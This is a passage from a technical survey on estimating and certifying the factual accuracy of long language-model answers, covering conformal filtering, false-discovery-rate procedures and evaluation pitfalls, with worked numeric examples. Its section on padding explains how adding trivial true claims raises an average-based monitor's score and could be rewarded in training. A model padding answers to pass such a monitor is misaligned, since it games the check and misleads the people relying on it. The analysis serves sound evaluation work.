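In the third row, each claim has an error rate of 32 percent on difficult subjects and 2 percent on the rest, which averages 5 percent. The errors are concentrated in fewer answers, so more answers are entirely right than if errors were independent. Multiplying the probabilities would underestimate the share of entirely right answers by 24 percentage points, and would also underestimate the share with three or more errors.

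The product is exact if each claim's probability is conditional on all the earlier claims being right. In the difficult-subject example, that probability rises from 0.95 for the first claim to 0.98 for the last, because a run of correct claims suggests an easy subject. Calibrating claims one at a time doesn't provide these conditional probabilities. To estimate the chance that an answer has no errors, a team should label whole answers and fit a curve that predicts those labels from either the product or the expected number of errors.

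However, the claim probabilities can be wrong even when the answer score is well calibrated. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a model to state a confidence for every claim, using labels only for the final outcome. If a wrong answer has ten steps, each with a stated confidence of 80 percent, the product is 11 percent. That is reasonable for a wrong answer, but the confidence in the individual steps is still too high. The paper reports that claim-level confidence was often too high for this reason.

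### Why errors occur together

Missing knowledge is one common cause of multiple errors in the same answer. If a model knows little about a person, it is likely to get their birthplace, employer and prizes wrong in the same biography.

A model's earlier mistakes can also shape what it writes next. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a model gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a biography to match. The sampled biographies agree with each other, but the model gives inconsistent answers when asked about the profession alone.

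*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how often one unsupported claim follows another. It compared claims only within answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, to reduce the effect of subject difficulty. In models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose with model size, although larger models made fewer errors. Using only mixed answers can't remove all the effect of difficulty, because neighbouring claims often concern the same part of a person's life.

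To separate these causes, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (*From Architecture to Output*, 2026) took 111 wrong answers from three models, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5 to 48.1 percent. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the benefit didn't depend on the fact being true. When asked for the fact by itself, the models were right in only 2 of the 111 cases. So what a model has already written affects its later errors, but the first error usually came from missing knowledge.

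Errors that directly follow another error are also harder to detect. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, was 28 to 34 percent lower for these follow-on errors, which outnumbered initial errors by 10,900 to 2,858. Calibrating on a set that contains mostly initial errors would therefore underestimate the probability that a claim following a false one is also false.

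Fan and colleagues tried raising the risk of every claim that comes after a doubtful one, by an amount that fades over later claims. Averaged over four models, the AUROC rose only from 0.849 to 0.856 on biographies and from 0.733 to 0.738 on other topics.

### Certifying that every claim is right

Multiplying probabilities requires knowing the dependence between errors, but a hypothesis test can avoid this. For each claim, the test computes a p-value for the null hypothesis "this claim is false". It certifies the answer only if it can reject this hypothesis for every claim, so the largest p-value decides:

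$$p_{\text{answer}} = \max_i p_i.$$

In this formula, p<sub>i</sub> is a p-value, so small values favour the claim. The null hypothesis for the answer is "at least one claim is false". If that is true, some claim j is false, and the test can certify the answer only if p<sub>j</sub> is at most α. This happens with probability at most α, so

$$P\bigl(\max_i p_i \le \alpha\bigr) \le P(p_j \le \alpha) \le \alpha.$$

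The proof uses only the p-value of one false claim, so the other claims can depend on it in any way. Statisticians call this procedure an intersection–union test. It needs no Bonferroni correction, because each extra claim adds a condition to meet, which can't make a false certificate more likely. An answer whose three claims have p-values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.04 passes at the 5 percent level, but it would fail if the last value were 0.20.

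Fewer labels are also needed when there is no correction for the number of claims. With conformal p-values, 19 labelled false claims are enough to reach the 0.05 level, however many claims the answer has. With Bonferroni's correction, flagging an answer when any of its 20 claims looks wrong would take at least 399 labelled correct claims at the same level.

The drawback is low power. If the test recognises each correct claim 95 percent of the time, independently, it certifies only 36 percent of entirely correct answers with 20 claims. Certifying 82 percent of them would require recognising 99 percent of correct claims. Few of the scores covered so far come close to that rate at a 5 percent error level.

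The guarantee also limits only what share of the incorrect answers the test certifies, and errors can make up a larger share of the certified answers. Suppose 640 of 1,000 answers contain an error and the test certifies 36 percent of the 360 correct ones, or about 130. It may also certify up to 5 percent of the 640, or 32, so up to about a fifth of the certified answers could contain an error.

The false claims in the calibration set must resemble those the test has to catch. A single false claim in an otherwise correct answer is the most dangerous case, because the other claims may pass. If most false claims in the set come from answers with many of them, isolated ones may get p-values that are too small. Giving each answer equal weight helps, but a team should also check the error rate separately on answers with only one false claim.

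### Averages in two studies of long answers

In February 2026, Bouchard and colleagues compared several ways to combine claim scores into a score for the whole answer. Five models wrote 500 biographies each and answered 400 questions on science and geography. Most of the claim scores measured how far the model's other sampled answers, usually ten, supported each claim. The researchers then correlated each answer's combined score with its share of correct claims.

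The mean worked best overall. The geometric mean and an average weighted by rank did better in about a fifth of the combinations of model and score. Using the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. But the share of correct claims is itself a mean, so the test favoured averaging. The result doesn't show which rule best predicts whether an answer contains any error. The researchers note that the minimum may suit high-risk uses.

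The best correlation for each model was between 0.60 and 0.74 for biographies, and between 0.37 and 0.62 for science and geography. The average claim score can therefore help rank answers. But most claim scores had an ECE above 0.1, so the average isn't a reliable estimate of the share of claims that are correct.

The study included one score based on token probabilities, the length-normalized probability of the whole answer. On biographies, its correlation with the share of correct claims was 0.56 for GPT-4o mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini models. The Gemini models reason before they answer by default, so a score computed only from the final text may not have reflected their uncertainty.

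Fan and colleagues compared token-based and sampling-based evidence at the claim level for five open models. Claim-conditioned probability, a token-based score, had an average AUROC of 0.65 on biographies and 0.53 on other topics, compared with 0.85 and 0.73 for the share of sampled answers that supported the claim. We can therefore infer little from the results for sampled answers about how well averages of token-based scores would work.

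Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AGSC*, tried to improve on the plain average by weighting topics. Their method samples five answers and uses an inference model to measure how well the other four support each sentence of the first. It skips some sentences that the others neither support nor contradict, and splits others into facts. It then groups the remaining units by topic. If γ<sub>hk</sub> is the degree to which unit h belongs to topic k, and U<sub>h</sub> is its uncertainty, the topic's size and uncertainty are

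$$M_k=\sum_h \gamma_{hk},\qquad U_k=\frac{1}{M_k}\sum_h \gamma_{hk}U_h.$$

The answer's uncertainty is the average of the U<sub>k</sub>, weighted by topic size. But each unit's memberships add up to 1, so the sizes add up to the number of units n, and the topics cancel:

$$\sum_k \frac{M_k}{n}\,U_k=\frac1n\sum_h U_h\sum_k\gamma_{hk}=\frac1n\sum_h U_h.$$

As written, the method is therefore a plain average, so removing the topics should not change the result. But Luo and colleagues report that removing them weakened the correlation with factual accuracy from 0.71 to 0.68 on GPT-4.1-mini's biographies, and from 0.37 to 0.20 on questions about varied topics. Putting each unit in exactly one topic should also leave the average unchanged, but the correlation on biographies fell to 0.53. The tested program probably differs from the formulas, so the source of the gain is unclear.

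Deciding which sentences to skip or split had a larger effect on biographies, where the correlation was 0.51 without it. It also made the method about 60 percent faster than splitting every sentence. Even if topic weights worked as intended, they would favour the main topics of an answer, so a single sentence about a drug's dose would get little weight.

### How padding raises an average

Adding claims that are almost certainly true can raise an answer's average claim probability without correcting anything. Suppose a biography has four claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. The model then adds six trivial claims, such as "Marsh was a person", each with a probability of 0.99.

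| Verdict | Four claims | With six trivial claims |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Expected number of errors | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Product | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The doubtful claim is as doubtful as before and the answer is slightly more likely to contain an error, but the answer's average has risen by 0.14. A monitor that accepts answers with averages above 0.8 would now accept this one.

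This becomes a practical problem when a developer trains a model on such a score. *Think Through Uncertainty* gives the model a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for each correct claim and −0.6 for each wrong one. This discourages guessing, because a claim raises the expected reward only if it is more than 60 percent likely to be right. But a trivial true claim still earns 0.4, so the method also requires claims to be relevant to the question.

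The product and the expected number of errors create the opposite incentive, because both improve when correct but slightly uncertain claims are left out, even if the reader needs them. A team comparing answers to the same question should therefore list the facts a useful answer must contain, count how many each answer covers, and report that count next to the expected number of errors.

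## Keeping or flagging claims with a limit on errors

Rejecting a whole answer discards its correct claims along with the wrong ones. It is often more useful to keep the claims that look reliable and remove or flag the rest, with a limit on errors among the kept claims. The limit can apply to the chance that an answer keeps any false claim, or to the false discovery rate, the expected share of mistakes among the claims a procedure selects.

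### Conformal factuality step by step

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that deletes the least certain claims from an answer. Each claim has a confidence score, say, between 0 and 1, and the method deletes claims that score below a threshold set using answers that people have labelled claim by claim.

1. For each calibration answer, find the lowest threshold above which every claim is right. This is the confidence of the answer's highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has no false claims.
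2. Sort the n thresholds from lowest to highest, and take the one with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here α is the permitted share of answers that still contain an error.
3. In a new answer, keep only the claims with a confidence above this threshold, and have a model merge them into readable text.

For example, suppose a calibration answer has claims with confidences of 0.96, 0.88, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.30, and the third and fifth are false. Removing both false claims takes a threshold of 0.70, which also removes the correct claim at 0.65. Suppose nine calibration answers have thresholds of 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70, 0.82 and 0.93. If 80 percent of filtered answers should be free of errors, the rank is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, so the eighth-lowest threshold, 0.82, is used. A new answer with confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 keeps its first three claims. At 90 percent the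 threshold is 0.93, and only the first claim remains. Any higher target would require more calibration answers.

The guarantee follows from ranks, as it does for a conformal p-value. The new answer has its own unknown threshold. If the ten answers are exchangeable, this threshold has at least an 80 percent chance of being among the eight lowest. If it is, the filter removes every false claim. The claims within an answer can depend on each other in any way, because each answer contributes only one threshold. The calibration answers can also contain errors, so a team doesn't need the entirely correct answers that E-valuator requires.

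Mohri and Hashimoto labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. They scored each claim by how often it appeared in five other sampled answers. For biographies, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers without errors from 25–30 percent to about 80 percent, but removed around half the claims. For questions from Google searches, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, it achieved a similar gain by removing only a tenth of the claims.

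They also tried a weaker guarantee that requires a chosen fraction of the kept claims to be right, but it let them keep only slightly more text.

The method depends on the most confident false claim in each answer, so a score with a good overall AUROC can still do poorly. If one answer in ten contains a false claim with nearly the highest possible confidence, the filter has to delete almost every claim to meet a 95 percent target.

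### What the guarantee leaves out

The 80 percent is an average over prompts and calibration sets, like the false alarm rate of a conformal test. It doesn't mean that any particular answer has an 80 percent chance of being right, and the rate can be much lower for obscure subjects than for familiar ones.

The guarantee also doesn't apply to answers from a different population than the calibration answers, and it counts an empty answer as correct. It assumes that the labels are right and that the model merging the claims neither adds nor removes any.

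### Guarantees for groups of prompts

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, addressed the variation between subjects. Their method extends the guarantee to every group G that the team defines in advance:

$$P(\text{all kept claims are right} \mid \text{prompt in } G) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The threshold comes from quantile regression, which predicts a chosen quantile from features of the prompt. If the features only mark which of several non-overlapping groups a prompt belongs to, this amounts to calibrating each group separately. With other features, the method can also handle overlapping groups, such as prompts from one medical specialty and prompts from one question source.

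They tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of 8,516 people, grouped by how many views each person's Wikipedia page received. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with popularity. The group method held the rate near its target by keeping more claims about popular people and fewer about obscure ones. But they allowed each biography up to three false claims, because the confidence scores were too weak to give a useful guarantee of no false claims.

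They also let the promised probability that all the remaining claims are true vary, so that the filter would keep at least 70 percent of an answer's claims. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a fixed 90 percent guarantee removed nearly the whole answer, while a 63 percent guarantee kept almost all of it. On a collection of medical questions, the promised probabilities ranged from 50 to 85 percent and matched the observed rates well. The reader gets a fuller answer and is told how reliable it is, but a 63 percent guarantee allows a 37 percent chance of at least one false claim.

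With better confidence scores, a system can keep more claims at the same reliability target. On the same medical questions, Cherian and colleagues learned a weighted combination of four confidence scores, which raised the average share of claims kept at a 90 percent target from 24 percent to 39 percent. GPT-3.5-Turbo both wrote the answers and labelled their claims by comparing them with reference answers, some of which were also written by a model.

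### Thresholds that adapt to the prompt

Groups are hard to define when prompts vary widely. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) instead train a small neural network to predict a safe cutoff from a numerical representation of the prompt. They divide each claim's uncertainty by the predicted cutoff and calibrate a single threshold for these ratios. Suppose the network predicts cutoffs of 0.50 for a well-known city and 0.20 for an obscure artwork. If the calibrated threshold is 0.9, the filter keeps claims with uncertainties up to 0.45 for the city and 0.18 for the artwork. The average guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, because the calibration uses separate answers.

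This study is especially relevant here because its claim scores come from token probabilities. Claim-conditioned probability was the best of six scores for all three models. For Mistral 7B, the area under its precision-recall curve was 0.36, compared with 0.27 for the product of token probabilities and 0.19 for random scores. The researchers then filtered answers on eight topics, with a target of 80 percent free of errors:

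| Model and method | Lowest rate for any topic | Highest rate for any topic | Correct claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, one threshold | 73% | 86% | 82% |
| Mistral 7B, adaptive | 79% | 82% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 12B, one threshold | 65% | 88% | 81% |
| Gemma 3 12B, adaptive | 78% | 81% | 81% |

The adaptive method made the rates much more even, although they varied more across random splits of the data. Calibrating each topic separately came slightly closer to the target, but that requires knowing the topic of every new prompt.

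The larger problem is that both methods deleted about four in five correct claims, even though one answer in five could still contain an error. Adaptive thresholds can distribute the deletions better, but they can't make a weak token-based score better at separating true claims from false ones.

### Claims that depend on each other logically

Deleting claims one at a time can leave text that no longer makes sense. If a solution says "x = 3, so 2x = 6, so 2x + 1 = 7" and the filter removes the middle step, the last step loses its support. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires each kept claim to follow from the question, accepted facts and the claims kept before it. According to the summary in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026), the method draws a graph of which claims depend on which, keeps a claim only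 together with the claims that support it, and calibrates on these connected sets.

One version also moves a claim's confidence towards the median confidence of the claims that depend on it. With equal weights, a claim with a confidence of 0.6 whose dependent claims have a median of 0.9 gets a score of 0.75. This makes the filter less likely to remove a claim that high-confidence claims depend on.

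Mo and colleagues go further and have the model rewrite a step when a checker finds that it violates scientific laws. They report 50.1 percent accuracy on physics problems, but give GPT-4's accuracy on the same test as both 43.5 and 45.8 percent, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

### How much useful content survives

In September 2026, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured what filtering removes from answers based on retrieved documents. They scored claims by their similarity to the documents, not by token probability. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini:

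| Questions and target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Non-empty answers with every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, a stricter target barely improved the non-empty answers. The overall rate reached 96 percent at the 95 percent target because nine in ten answers were empty. On TriviaQA, the non-empty answers did become more reliable.

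Each test used only 30 calibration answers, so the strictest target removed more claims than it would with more data. At 95 percent, the rank is 31 × 0.95, rounded up to 30, so the most extreme calibration answer sets the threshold. This makes the effective target 30/31, or about 97 percent.

In March 2026, Chen, Chen and colleagues tested filtering on a broader range of tasks, covering biographies, mathematics and search questions, in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* At high targets, filtering left many answers empty, and no scoring method kept a large share of the correct claims. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting how often an answer keeps any claims and how often it keeps enough correct information to answer the question.

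They also applied thresholds calibrated on GPT-4's answers to answers from Qwen3-4B. With this mismatch, the share of answers without errors could fall below the target, especially at high targets and in mathematics. Some scores stayed on target, but only by removing many more correct claims, and those scores did not stay on target consistently for other models. A team should therefore recalibrate when it changes the model.

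In another test, the researchers replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims with plausible false ones. To make the test hard, they used only false claims that a model judged it might have written itself. The share of answers without errors dropped sharply. When a quarter of the true claims in the test answers had been replaced, adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set brought that share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. Adding only 10 percent left the share far below the target.

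Larger scoring models didn't reliably help. A small inference model that compared claims with the reference text matched or beat the confidence scores of much larger language models. Chen and colleagues report that it used over 100 times less computation, though their single-pass estimates imply about 30 times less for one of the models. This approach requires a trustworthy reference text, which a monitor with only token probabilities doesn't have.

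### Limiting the share of mistakes

A guarantee that every kept claim is right may be stricter than a user needs. Controlling the false discovery rate allows some mistakes, as long as they make up a small share of the selected claims on average. A "discovery" is a rejected null hypothesis, so its meaning depends on which null hypothesis is used. If the null hypothesis is "this claim is false", a discovery is an accepted claim, and a false discovery is a false claim that was accepted. If it is "this claim is correct", a discovery is a flagged claim, and a false discovery is a correct claim that was flagged.

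The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

$$\frac{K}{k}\,p_{(k)} \le \alpha,$$

and rejects the null hypotheses with the k smallest p-values. The false discovery rate is then at most α if the p-values are independent or have certain kinds of positive dependence.

Claims from one answer may not meet this condition. A correction by Benjamini and Yekutieli allows for any dependence. It divides α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, the sum that also appears in Hommel's rule. For ten claims the sum is 2.93, so a 20 percent limit requires running the procedure at 6.8 percent.

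### The e-BH procedure on ten claims

Wang and Ramdas (2021), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, designed a version for e-values, called e-BH, that needs no correction for dependence. It sorts the e-values from largest to smallest, finds the largest k for which

$$k\,e_{[k]} \ge \frac{K}{\alpha},$$

and rejects the null hypotheses with the k largest e-values. Suppose ten claims have the e-values below for the null hypothesis "this claim is false", and the limit is 20 percent. The product must then be at least 10 / 0.2 = 50.

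| k | E-value | k × e-value | At least 50? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | Yes |
| 2 | 45 | 90 | Yes |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | Yes |
| 4 | 12 | 48 | No |
| 5 | 6 | 30 | No |
| 6 | 3 | 18 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | No |
| 8 | 0.8 | 6.4 | No |
| 9 | 0.5 | 4.5 | No |
| 10 | 0.2 | 2 | No |

The procedure keeps three claims. The fourth would have needed an e-value of 12.5. If we converted the e-values to p-values by taking 1/e and applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, we would keep no claims.

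The proof is short. If the procedure accepts R claims, each has an e-value of at least K/(αR), so 1/R is at most αe/K. Each accepted false claim adds 1/R to the share of mistakes, so

$$\text{share of mistakes} \le \sum_{\text{false claims}} \frac{\alpha\,e_i}{K}.$$

The e-value of a false claim averages at most 1, and these averages can be summed even when the e-values depend on each other. If K<sub>0</sub> of the K claims are false, the expected share of false claims among those kept is therefore at most αK<sub>0</sub>/K, and so at most α. By the same argument, if the e-values are slightly wrong and average 1.1 for false claims, a limit of 20 percent rises to at most 22 percent.

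The proof holds for any set of accepted claims in which every e-value is at least K divided by α times the size of the set. A team can therefore choose a set that makes sense as text. Suppose the claim with an e-value of 30 depends on the one with 12. The team can drop both and keep the other two, because a set of two requires each e-value to be at least 25.

Large e-values are hard to obtain. If only one claim is accepted, it needs an e-value of at least 50 here, and the calibrator 0.5/√p reaches that only when the p-value is 0.0001 or less. Wang and Ramdas note that e-BH will typically have no more power than Benjamini–Hochberg if the e-values come only from converted p-values. e-BH is more useful when the e-values come from likelihood ratios or the dependence is unknown.

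### Conformal selection

Conformal selection combines ranks from a labelled calibration set with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. To accept claims, one counts the false calibration claims with confidence at least as high as the new claim's, adds 1, and divides by n + 1, where n is the number of all calibration claims, true and false.

Suppose 40 of 199 calibration claims are false. Among ten new claims, five have counts of 0, 1, 3, 7 and 13, and the other five have counts of at least 20. Adding one to each count and dividing by 200 gives 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.07 for the first five claims and values above 0.10 for the rest. At a 10 percent limit, the cutoffs for the ten values, from smallest to largest, rise from 0.01 to 0.10 in steps of 0.01. The procedure accepts the first four claims because the fourth value meets its cutoff of 0.04 and every later value exceeds its own.

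An ordinary conformal p-value would compare each claim only with the 40 false ones and divide by 41. The smallest possible value would be 0.024, and the procedure would accept nothing. Dividing by 200 instead takes into account that false claims are fairly rare. The chance that a claim is false and also gets a value of at most t is then at most t, which is enough to control the false discovery rate. But this requires new claims to be false about as often as calibration claims, so the guarantee could fail for an article on an obscure subject, where more claims may be false.

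The new claims should also be independent of each other, but claims from the same answer are not. Conformal selection is therefore better suited to choosing among many separate answers, each with one score and one label. In the example, correcting for arbitrary dependence would leave no accepted claims.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by treating each answer as one unit. The method calibrates a confidence threshold that limits the share of false claims among those kept, averaged over answers. Raising the threshold can increase this share, for example by removing the only correct claim and leaving a false one. The method therefore starts with the strictest threshold and relaxes it only while the average over the calibration answers and the new answer stays within the limit, counting the new answer as entirely false. With 99 calibration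 answers and a 10 percent limit, the calibration answers' shares of false claims can add up to at most 9.

On the medical questions that Cherian and colleagues used, this method stayed within the limit and kept at least as many correct claims as two alternatives. The theorem adds an allowance to the limit for how much the threshold depends on any single calibration answer, and it assumes that the share of false claims changes smoothly with the threshold. Without smoothing, this assumption fails because the share jumps whenever a claim is removed, so the experiment is better evidence than the theorem that the method stays within the limit.

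### What a patient and an editor would each want

If all kept claims are right in 95 percent of answers, the false discovery rate within answers is at most 5 percent, because mistakes can occur only in the other 5 percent of answers. But a low false discovery rate doesn't guarantee that most answers are free of errors. In the earlier example of 20 claims with independent errors, 5 percent of claims were wrong, and 64 percent of answers contained at least one error.

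Someone reading an answer about a medicine would want the guarantee that all kept claims are right, since a single wrong dose can do harm. This guarantee should hold for each type of medical question, and the system should show when it has removed a claim. An answer whose claims are all correct can still be dangerous if the filter removed a correct warning about combining two drugs, and none of these guarantees covers such omissions.

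An editor checking an article of 100 claims can tolerate some mistakes and usually wants a limit on the false discovery rate. If the null hypothesis is "this claim is correct" and the limit is 20 percent, a list of 15 flagged claims should typically include no more than about three false alarms. The limit doesn't control how many errors the list misses. If the editor wants to leave some claims unchecked, the null hypothesis should be "this claim is false", and the limit should be low enough that the editor would accept printing the errors among the unchecked claims.

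## Testing whether a rule works

Limits on error rates hold only under stated assumptions, and they don't ensure that a score separates wrong claims from right ones. A team therefore has to test its rule on labelled answers like those it will be used on. Even then, common ways of labelling claims and measuring how well a score ranks them can make a weak rule look strong.

### A test procedure

The procedure starts from the decision that the score will inform and the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose checking a claim costs 2 dollars and publishing an error costs 40. A check then pays for itself whenever the claim's probability of being wrong is above 2/40, or 5 percent. The costs also help to choose a threshold. In this example, 100 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a check always reveals the error:

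| Policy | Power | False alarm rate | Claims checked | Precision | Checks | Missed errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 60% | 5% | 105 | 57% | $210 | $1,600 | $1,810 |
| Loose threshold | 80% | 20% | 260 | 31% | $520 | $800 | $1,320 |
| Check everything | 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 10% | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The loose threshold has much lower precision than the strict one, but it saves 490 dollars. Once the team has settled the costs, it can run the test:

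1. Split the data by answer into one part for choosing and fitting the rule, one for calibration and one for the final test. All claims from an answer go into the same part. If the model answered a question several times, keep those answers together too, as Agnimo and colleagues did.
2. Record the token scores once, and apply every rule to the same scores, claims and labels. Include the number of tokens as a rule of its own, because a rule that can't beat it adds little.
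3. Report AUROC across answers and within answers, the calibration error, and the power and precision at the highest false alarm rate the team can tolerate.
4. Compute intervals by resampling answers. Draw as many answers as the test set contains, with replacement, and keep all the claims of each one. Recompute every measure, repeat this 1,000 times, and take the middle 95 percent of the results. To compare two rules, compute their difference in each resample.

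Resampling individual claims would make the intervals too narrow. Suppose a test set has 100 answers with 12 claims each, and errors in the same answer have a correlation of 0.2. The 1,200 claims then determine the error rate only as precisely as 375 independent claims would, because 1,200 / (1 + 11 × 0.2) = 375.

The share of wrong claims also belongs in the report, because measures based on precision depend on it. One of the scores Bouchard and colleagues tested measures whether other sampled answers entail a claim. In biographies, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90 for both Gemini-2.5-Flash and GPT-4o, but its AUROC was 0.79 for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 0.72 for GPT-4o. The precision-recall areas probably match because GPT-4o made fewer errors, which makes it easier to pick out correct claims with high precision.

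### Ranking across answers and within one answer

A high AUROC can come entirely from telling easy subjects from hard ones. Suppose a monitor scores two biographies with ten claims each. One, about a famous person, has nine right claims and one wrong one, all with a risk score of 0.1. The other, about an obscure person, has one right claim and nine wrong ones, all with a risk score of 0.9. The AUROC over all 20 claims is 0.90. Within each biography it is 0.5 because all the scores are tied, so the monitor can't help find the one error in the famous person's biography. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with the same numbers, using questions and repeated responses instead of biographies and claims.

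Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of ranking. If λ is the share of right–wrong pairs in which both claims come from the same answer, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}.$$

In the example, both claims come from the same biography in 18 of the 100 pairs, and the monitor ranks 81 of the other 82 pairs correctly, so the pooled AUROC is 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.99 = 0.90. With 100 answers of equal length and equal error rates, only 1 percent of pairs come from the same answer, so the pooled AUROC hardly depends on how well the monitor ranks claims within an answer.

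Real tests show the same gap. Bulut reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal signals after four tokens to predict whether its solution to a math problem will be correct. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) compares predictors of whether an AI agent will fail at a task. A predictor given only each task's difficulty had a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but exactly 0.5 within tasks. Predictors that used the agent's actions had pooled AUROCs of 0.73 to 0.75, but only 0.50 to 0.54 within tasks.

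Zhou and colleagues tested both kinds of ranking with four measures of certainty based on token probabilities. They averaged each measure over responses by five reasoning models to mathematics and science questions. In all 20 combinations of measure and model, certainty was better at identifying questions the model usually got right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question. For GPT-OSS-20B, the AUROC within questions was near 0.5 for every measure.

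Ranking across questions is still useful. Zhou and colleagues used certainty early in a response to decide how many responses to generate, and certainty near the end to weight the responses in a vote on the final answer. This method generated 82 percent fewer tokens than always taking a majority vote among 256 responses, and accuracy rose from 78.7 to 79.5 percent. A team deciding which answers to review also needs ranking across answers, but an editor looking for errors in one article needs ranking within that article.

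Pooling can reverse the order of two methods, as *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) points out. One method may rank better within every subject but do worse when the subjects are pooled, because its scores don't follow the subjects' difficulty. To measure ranking within answers, a team should compute the AUROC separately for each answer that has both right and wrong claims and average the results.

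### SALT: long answers with exact labels

Labelling errors complicate most of these measurements. SALT, a benchmark presented in July 2026, avoids them by using tasks with exactly one correct output. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, wrote programs that generate new examples of six tasks together with their solutions:

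| Task | What the model must write | Small units |
|---|---|---|
| DNA translation | The complement of each letter in a DNA sequence | 28,972 |
| Kronecker product | Every entry of one matrix times every entry of another | 8,618 |
| First-order logic | The truth value of each variable that follows from given formulas | 8,410 |
| Words collection | All words of one kind in a passage, in order | 6,000 |
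| Code | The output of a Python function | 1,934 |
| Matrix multiplication | The product of two matrices | 863 |

A small unit is the smallest part with its own meaning, such as one number in a matrix. The researchers also scored lines, such as whole matrix rows. A unit counts as correct only if it exactly matches the solution at the same position, so −135 is wrong where the solution has 135, and one omitted item can make all the later ones wrong. The main results are averages over the six tasks and cover 55 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers also tested fewer models on two further tasks, grid puzzles and mazes.

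**Choice of rule.** The sum of the log-probabilities, which ranks units in the same order as the product of the probabilities, had significantly better AUROCs than the other rules. This agrees with Fadeeva and colleagues' and Dentan and colleagues' results for short claims and segments. Several other rules had the best calibration and differed little from each other. The main text lists the highest token probability in the unit as the best by a tiny margin, while an appendix lists perplexity as the best. Rules based on token probabilities had better ranking and calibration than the confidence that models stated when asked.

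The comparison did not include the lowest token probability or a rule based only on length. Leaving out the length-only rule matters because a longer line has more chances to contain an error, and a sum assigns it a higher risk even if every token is equally probable. Length may therefore explain part of the sum's advantage.

**Unit size.** Ranking was much weaker for small units than for lines. Within single answers, the AUROC for small units was mostly between 0.45 and 0.7, so for many models the scores were little better than guessing. The gap between small units and lines was narrow for DNA and much wider for collecting words. Calibration changed less with unit size and was slightly better for small units.

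Histogram binning gave the lowest calibration error but harmed ranking. It assigns the same probability to every score in a bin, so differences within the bin disappear. If a bin happens to have lower accuracy than one with lower scores, the order of the two bins also reverses. A team can avoid this by ranking claims by raw score and using the binned probability only to report how likely each claim is to be right.

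The low calibration error is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Amit and colleagues fitted the bins separately for each model, task and type of prompt. With enough data, even an uninformative score would look well calibrated after such a fit.

The researchers compared models trained to reason with ordinary models of the same design and size, and also asked the ordinary models to reason step by step. Reasoning raised accuracy and lowered calibration error, but lowered AUROC. They attribute the better calibration entirely to the higher accuracy.

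The size of the AUROC loss is uncertain. The main text gives a relative drop of 23.3 percent, while an appendix gives median drops of about 5 percent for reasoning models, 2 percent for step-by-step prompts and 11.6 percent for both together. A 5 percent drop would lower an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.67, and a 23.3 percent drop would lower it to 0.54. The scores covered only the final answer, so they would have missed any uncertainty the model had already resolved in its reasoning.

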